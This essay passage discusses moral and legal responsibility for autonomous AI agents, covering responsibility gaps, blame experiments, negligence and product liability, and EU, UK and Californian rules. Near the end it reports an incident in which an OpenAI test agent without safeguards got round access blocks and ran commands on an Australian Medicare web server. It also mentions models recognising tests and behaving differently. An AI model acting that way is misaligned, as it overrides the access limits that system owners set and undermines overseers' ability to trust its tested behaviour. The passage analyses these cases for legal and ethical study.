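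They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone who just presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what happens, but may have too little information to make a real decision. Someone with a good deal of influence may still misunderstand what the system can do. They therefore start from guidance control, an idea the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain how people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine their actions. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A shopper who buys a bottle of wine has this control if, for example, she would have put it back on learning it was corked.

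Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for human control of an autonomous system:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person should understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

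The booking agent that cancelled the ticket failed the tracking condition because it responded to a possible saving rather than the user's much stronger reason to be in Leeds by eleven. If her meeting had moved to the afternoon, an agent that tracked her reasons would have been more likely to give up the morning train. The tracing condition would require someone, perhaps the developer who approved the refund tool, to know that the agent could cancel tickets and that they would be responsible if it cancelled the wrong ones.

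An agent could meet both conditions even if nobody watched it work or knew which train it would choose. Human control, in this sense, is compatible with independence from supervision and with considerable executive autonomy. It requires a kind of predictability, since someone who knows the relevant reasons and facts should be able to expect the agent to choose an action that fits them. Such control is harder to reconcile with motivational autonomy, because an agent with ends of its own might act on those instead.

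Tracking is hard to define when people's reasons conflict. The company might want to sell expensive tickets while the user wants cheap ones. Tracking is also hard to verify because, given Bellot and colleagues' theorem, a good record in familiar conditions doesn't prove that an agent will track anyone's reasons in new ones. And naming a responsible person doesn't give her any control. If the developer had no power to delay the refund tool, naming her would only decide in advance who gets blamed.

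The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) use the idea of guidance control to argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Any designer, manufacturer or regulator who failed to take proper care is indirectly to blame for the harm, and if everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame. They argue that the real problem is a "control gap", which occurs when a machine's control over its own behaviour doesn't keep risks to a morally acceptable level. On this view, the company should worry less about whom to blame for the cancelled ticket than about whether the agent should have been able to cancel tickets at all.

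This seems right about the cancelled ticket. A defender of Matthias couldn't show that somebody is to blame for a serious harm just by pointing out that victims often feel so, since people can feel that way after a tree falls on a car. A better objection is that indirect blame may be spread among too many people to matter. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an article in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, notes that responsibility is harder to assign when a system is more complex. If a hundred engineers were each slightly careless, there may be plenty of blame in total but nobody who deserves much of it. That problem also arises with aircraft and banks, so it isn't peculiar to autonomous machines.

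In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard also rejects the gap, but he does so because he sees moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. For example, after the agent cancelled the ticket, the company could explain what had happened, apologise and limit the refund tool, even if it hadn't predicted the cancellation. This is a reasonable account of how people deal with harm. Matthias could reply that a flexible practice may still be unjust, since a company can easily find a junior employee to blame.

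Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because some moral choices are tragic and a machine can relieve people of them. One example might be choosing which of two patients gets a hospital's only ventilator. But somebody would still have to decide to use the machine and choose how it ranks patients, so the responsibility might only move to an earlier, less visible decision.

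### Could the agent itself be responsible?

Matthias and Sparrow both assume that the machine can't take the blame. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) proposed a middle position, in which some machines are moral agents, accountable for what they do but not responsible for it. A system qualifies if its actions can cause moral good or harm and it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can affect each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to its environment. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

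In their view, responsibility also requires mental states such as intentions, which these systems may not have. Calling a system accountable identifies it as the source of a harm, so people can modify, isolate or delete it without deciding whether it is guilty. The company could do this with the booking agent after the missed meeting.

Even a bit that switches between 0 and 1 by itself would be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, though it wouldn't count as a moral agent because it is neither interactive nor adaptable. Whether a system has these properties also depends on what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. To a user, the booking agent seems to learn from past trips. An engineer who can see the whole program may see only fixed rules operating on a growing record, and so nothing adaptable. The engineer, who can best predict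 the system, would then have the least reason to call it a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the purpose of an inquiry determines which level is appropriate, but it is odd if a system can stop being a moral agent because someone reads its code.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that artefacts can be part of moral action but can't be moral agents. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that she distinguishes programs from simple tools such as hammers because programs have their makers' intentions built into them. A search engine finds pages because its programmers intended it to, and the user adds another intention by typing a query. A traffic light and a police officer can direct the same cars, but Johnson denies that doing the same job makes them morally the same.

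Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio applied this idea to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The software was essential to the fraud, but it was people at the company who intended to deceive regulators. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "triadic agency" for this combination of designers' intentions, users' intentions and the artefact's causal contribution.

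This explains the Volkswagen case well but fits some current agents less well. Language models have also learned to recognise tests, and as far as anyone knows, their developers did not intend them to behave differently when they recognise one. Johnson claims that the intentions of designers and users wholly determine the intentionality of such a system. That is plausible for a search engine whose programmers wrote every rule, but training can give an agent tendencies that nobody wanted. Like Popa, who traces a machine's goals to people, Johnson could say that the developers at least intended to train and release the agent. They did, and that may make them responsible, but for the risk they took rather than for an intention that the agent carries out.

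Johnson uses "autonomy" in a much stronger sense than Floridi and Sanders. She and Merel Noorman accept that machines can be autonomous in the engineers' sense, but they think moral agency requires the freedom to choose how to act, which they attribute only to humans. Tollon objects that this makes the moral status of machines depend on whether humans have free will, a question philosophers may never settle. He would rather stop using "autonomy" in this debate.

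Much of the disagreement is about words. A machine can easily be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense without being autonomous in Johnson's, and neither side thinks current machines deserve blame. They do disagree about whether it helps to call a machine accountable. Doing so might encourage people to fix a dangerous system quickly, without waiting to find a culprit, but it might also give a company an easy way to blame the agent instead of itself.

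### Whom people blame

People blame machines, whatever philosophers conclude. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* tested how much this blame depends on the machine's autonomy. English speakers from the UK and the US, recruited online, read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. They then rated Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen what happened.

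In the first experiment, 50 people rated a case in which Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and it decided by itself to hack the bank. Their average causality rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for Brown (d_z = 0.78), and their average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown (d_z = 0.66). The effect size d_z is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

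The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied what the AI decided. In one version, Brown told it to hack the bank. In another, he asked only for money. In the third, he just told the AI he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence on society.

| Who decided what | Causality: Brown / AI | Effect size | Blame: Brown / AI | Effect size |
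|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means | 82 / 62 | 0.52 | 87 / 47 | 0.96 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI the means | 51 / 80 | 0.69 | 50 / 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 48 / 78 | 0.58 | 49 / 73 | 0.44 |

When the AI had executive autonomy, meaning that it chose the means, participants shifted much of the blame from Brown to the AI. Motivational autonomy seemed to add almost nothing, since the difference in causality ratings between the last two versions was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may treat an AI that follows orders as a reliable mechanism that predictably passes on the effects of the user's decision. When the AI chooses its own means, the connection between the user and the harm seems weaker.

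In a third experiment, with 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to rob the bank, participants rated the human's causality at just over 92 and the AI's at about 27. The paper reports an effect size of −0.28 for this difference, but that must be a mistake because the test statistic implies about 1.8. Participants also judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same conduct. They gave an average blame rating of 87 to a human who followed an order to hack the bank and 47 to an AI that did the same.

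The fourth experiment, again with 160 people, added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run such tests. Participants thought the developer had played a large part in causing the losses. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for Brown, especially when he had asked only for money, but hardly changed those for the AI. The paper's results section for this experiment mostly repeats the one for the fifth, so these findings are harder to check than the others.

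The last experiment, with 160 more people, described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, the average causality rating was 78 for the tool, 69 for the language model and 25 for Brown. Brown's rating had been 51 when the AI was described as a single system.

The researchers say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since participants still held humans responsible when the AI acted autonomously. But Matthias claimed that holding them responsible would be unfair, not that people wouldn't do it. A survey can show whom people blame, and perhaps which arguments they will find convincing, but their judgments need a separate justification, and some are hard to justify. Participants blamed Brown about as much when he had only mentioned his campaign as when he had told the AI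 to make money. Describing the AI as two components roughly halved his causality rating, although his conduct was the same. Participants also thought the AI could foresee the harm better when it had chosen to hack the bank (69) than when Brown had told it to (52). An AI explicitly ordered to break into a bank should have been at least as able to foresee that customers would lose money, so participants may have inferred how much it could foresee from how much they blamed it.

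## How does the law treat autonomy and foreseeability?

Courts often have to decide who pays for a loss even when nobody deserves much blame. Suppose the user asks for a ticket to Leeds for under £80, and the booking agent has no limit on its payment tool. It misreads the railway's website and buys a group ticket for the wrong day for £800. This empties the user's account, so she can't buy another ticket and misses her meeting with a client in Leeds, who loses the £300 he paid to hire a room. The user at least chose to use the agent, but the client had no part in that decision.

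In law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected harm of that kind. Liability for negligence depends on foreseeability, while strict liability largely doesn't.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, so the ship's operators didn't have to pay for the fire damage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, causing an explosion. The boy won because a burn was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

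In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to artificial agents. Since the legal test concerns the kind of harm and not exactly how it happens, they argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, it doesn't matter that the company running the booking service could not have predicted the group ticket. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for controlling agents, which gives them a reason to stress the legal danger, but the cases they rely on are well established.

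Their argument works only if the harm is described reasonably specifically, for example as "an unwanted purchase". If "harm caused by an agent" were specific enough, any harm an agent caused would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would have no effect.

Even a foreseeable risk may be small enough to ignore. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Balls had reached the road only about six times in 30 years, so the club was not negligent. The company could use this defence if its agent made such purchases once in ten million bookings, but not if they were common and easy to prevent.

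The client has a different problem because he has lost only money. English courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on other work it couldn't do during the power cut, although that loss was just as foreseeable. The client will therefore probably get nothing from the company, however autonomous the agent was. The user is better off because she has a contract with the company, and consumers can generally expect a service to be provided with reasonable care and skill.

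### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Few claims like these have reached the courts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tried to reduce the uncertainty with a legal statement on unintended harm. It published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues), does not bind judges.

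The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for unforeseeable uses of it. The company that built the booking service therefore faces more risk than the company that trained its language model, even though the language model picked the ticket. Pinsent Masons infers in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable, but this seems too simple given the difference between the two kinds of developer.

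Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, explains that it treats autonomy as the main characteristic of AI. It uses "autonomy" to mean an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. This merges autonomy with unpredictability, so a predictable unsupervised system might not count as AI. It also means that a defendant can't escape liability just by showing that the system was unpredictable, since every system the statement covers is. The defendant has to show that the kind of act in question was unforeseeable.

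The client might have been better off in one respect if a human assistant had made the mistake, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. This rule, called vicarious liability, doesn't apply to AI systems because they are not legal persons. Someone harmed by an agent usually has to find a person or company that was careless in designing, testing or supervising it. Duties that the law doesn't allow anyone to delegate are an exception. A hospital trust, for instance, can't escape its duty to a patient by blaming the supplier of a faulty AI tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists such duties among the topics the taskforce expanded in its final version.

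A court might also find the user partly at fault if the agent showed her the £800 price for a minute before paying and she ignored it. If the court put her share of the responsibility at a quarter, she would recover £600.

### Liability without fault

Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a car's brakes fail because of a manufacturing defect, the manufacturer can be liable even if it tested every car properly.

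In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably doesn't cover a program that isn't part of a physical product, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes. It would cover a defective robot that dropped a suitcase on someone's foot, but probably not the booking agent. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly includes software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still cover earlier ones. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

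But the user and the client could not recover their money under the directive. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes, and leaves purely financial losses to other laws. If the agent had deleted the user's family photographs instead of buying the ticket, she might have had a claim. So the rules that make it hardest for a company to rely on unpredictability don't cover the harm a purchasing agent is most likely to cause.

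Foreseeability still matters under the directive. It takes foreseeable use into account, and it generally allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Countries can remove this defence for some types of product. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't rely on its own failure to look. If a few hundred ordinary test bookings would have exposed the agent's trouble with group tickets, the defence would fail.

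### Who has to pay for the ticket?

The taskforce left out the question of when an AI system's purchase creates a binding contract. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed it in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it.

The Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. According to Reed and colleagues, who rely on an article by Xiaoshui Zhai, the user is responsible for a transaction unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. The rule on unexpected actions also requires that the user could not reasonably have expected the transaction.

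The railway sells group tickets every day and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so under this rule the user would have to pay the £800 and try to recover it from the company. If the agent had offered £8,000 for an £80 ticket, the railway should have realised that something was wrong. The rule depends on what the buyer and the seller could each have expected, and the seller may know nothing about the policy of the buyer's agent.

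### Autonomy in the AI Act and California's AB 316

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment, but doesn't have to. This definition has applied since February 2025. In the preamble, autonomy means some degree of independence from human involvement, so the Act uses the engineers' sense of the word.

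The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 set a low threshold for autonomy. They exclude systems that work only under full manual control, but a system that produces its output by itself can qualify even if a person types in the input. The booking agent meets this condition whether or not it asks before paying. A simple thermostat also works without human involvement, but it probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because it follows a fixed rule that people wrote.

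Autonomy therefore helps determine whether something is an AI system, but the strictness of the rules depends mainly on how the system is used. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, an organisation that uses one will have to follow the developer's instructions, provide competent oversight and suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Booking train tickets is not listed as a high-risk use. The Act regulates how people develop and use AI, and wouldn't by itself entitle the user or the client to compensation.

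California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues over harm from AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, for example by arguing that no reasonable company would have expected the harm. AB 316 therefore doesn't impose strict liability, although it may prevent arguments about autonomy from distracting a jury from foreseeability.

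A tribunal may reach the same result without such a statute. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

A larger case may test how much developers must do to prevent harm by autonomous systems. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

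### Rules built on knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues examined the regulation of online platforms, personal data and financial services in the UK, and the EU's AI Act. They argue that regulators generally assume that a business can predict the risks of its activities, control them and explain what went wrong. These assumptions are harder to defend if the business lets an agent choose the means.

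They also point out that the relevant knowledge is spread along a supply chain. The developer of the booking agent's language model might know that it sometimes misreads tables of prices, but not that anyone will use it to buy tickets. The company knows what it uses the model for, but may not know about this weakness, perhaps because the developer keeps its test results confidential. A risk can also arise from combining components, as when a model that misreads one table in a thousand is connected to a payment tool with no spending limit. Each supplier might then have noticed nothing wrong with its own part.

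Regulation can discourage a company from finding out about risks. If the company keeps detailed records of its agent's mistakes, a regulator can use them to show that the company knew about a problem. A company that monitors less can more plausibly say it didn't know.

Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party, but extend some duties to its suppliers:

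- Regulators could require businesses to obtain information and cooperation from their suppliers by contract. The UK's financial regulator already does this when firms outsource important functions.
- Regulators could supervise the largest AI suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can already designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system.
- Regulators would oversee systems while they are running, probably with the help of other AI systems, instead of mainly reviewing failures afterwards.
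- Until better measures exist, regulators would expect an AI system to perform at least as well as a person in the same situation.

The human standard would help the user in the £800 case, since a competent assistant told to spend under £80 would not have bought the group ticket. It is less clear how to apply the standard to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people overall but some that no person would make. If the court compares single decisions, the company loses, but if it compares error rates, the company may win. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares overall levels of safety, requiring approved vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

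Microsoft funded the research, although the proposals would give large AI suppliers more duties, not fewer.

### The case for existing duties

One reply is that a business can be responsible for an agent's choices without predicting them, because it chose to use the agent and decided what the agent could do. Reed and colleagues describe this view in data protection law, where the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the rules. If the organisation lets an agent make some of those decisions, its choice to use the agent is itself a decision about why and how to process the data.

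The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, holding that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and acting on its output.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar position from a theory of how independent parts of a system cooperate. He gives the agent's owner "ultimate" responsibility for it and the end user "final" responsibility for choosing to use the service. He offers this as a way to trace causes, not as a statement of existing law. It isn't obvious why a user who clicked "accept" should bear final responsibility for a flaw she couldn't have known about.

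The reply is strongest where the business could have set a simple limit, such as an £80 cap on payments. Reed and colleagues accept this point and say that businesses should use technical restrictions to keep agents within what the business expects. The reply is weaker if the harm comes from something the agent had to be able to do, or from a weakness that only the model's developer could have found.

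Reed and colleagues note that regulators often publish guidance and are more lenient with businesses that follow it, so a strict duty to achieve a result can gradually become more like a less demanding duty of diligence. Existing rules can usually identify someone to hold liable, but that party may lack the information to prevent the next failure. Suppliers' test results would help the company avoid another £800 purchase whether or not the law makes suppliers share the cost.

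### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent it was testing without its public models' usual safeguards to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the test, drawing on documents the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

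The agent found a way to run commands on the server through a public page without a password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met blocks that clearly meant "no" and found a way around them.

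A court considering negligence would have to ask what OpenAI could have foreseen at the time. The attack on Hugging Face and AISI's unsanctioned runs happened in July, so they don't show what a reasonable developer would have expected in June. OpenAI could argue that an agent breaking into a government website for health statistics was then almost unheard of. But it had given an agent without the usual safeguards a research question and access to the live internet. It didn't have to know about the flaw in the Medicare website to foresee that such an agent might try to get round a block. On the UK taskforce's test, which is not Australian law, this defence looks weak. A developer would find it harder to use the same defence for an agent it tested today.

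The government might still struggle to recover much, because its main costs were probably for investigating the breach and making its systems safer, and these may again count as purely financial losses.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. This delay had nothing to do with the agent's autonomy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes a parliamentary hearing on 6 October at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

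Under Australian criminal law, the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data generally requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and proving that it should have foreseen those actions would not prove that it intended them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

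HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. But the Australian Federal Police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the access was lawful.

In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. It plans mandatory safety standards, compulsory incident reporting within a set time, and a regulator that can test models and penalise companies. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that these measures will be part of AI legislation planned for 2027. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems.

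Prosecutors would presumably not have to prove that a company intended its agent to break in anywhere. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, and a company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent it. If the AI offence includes a similar defence, courts will still have to decide which behaviour a developer should have anticipated, but the developer will have to prove that its precautions were adequate.
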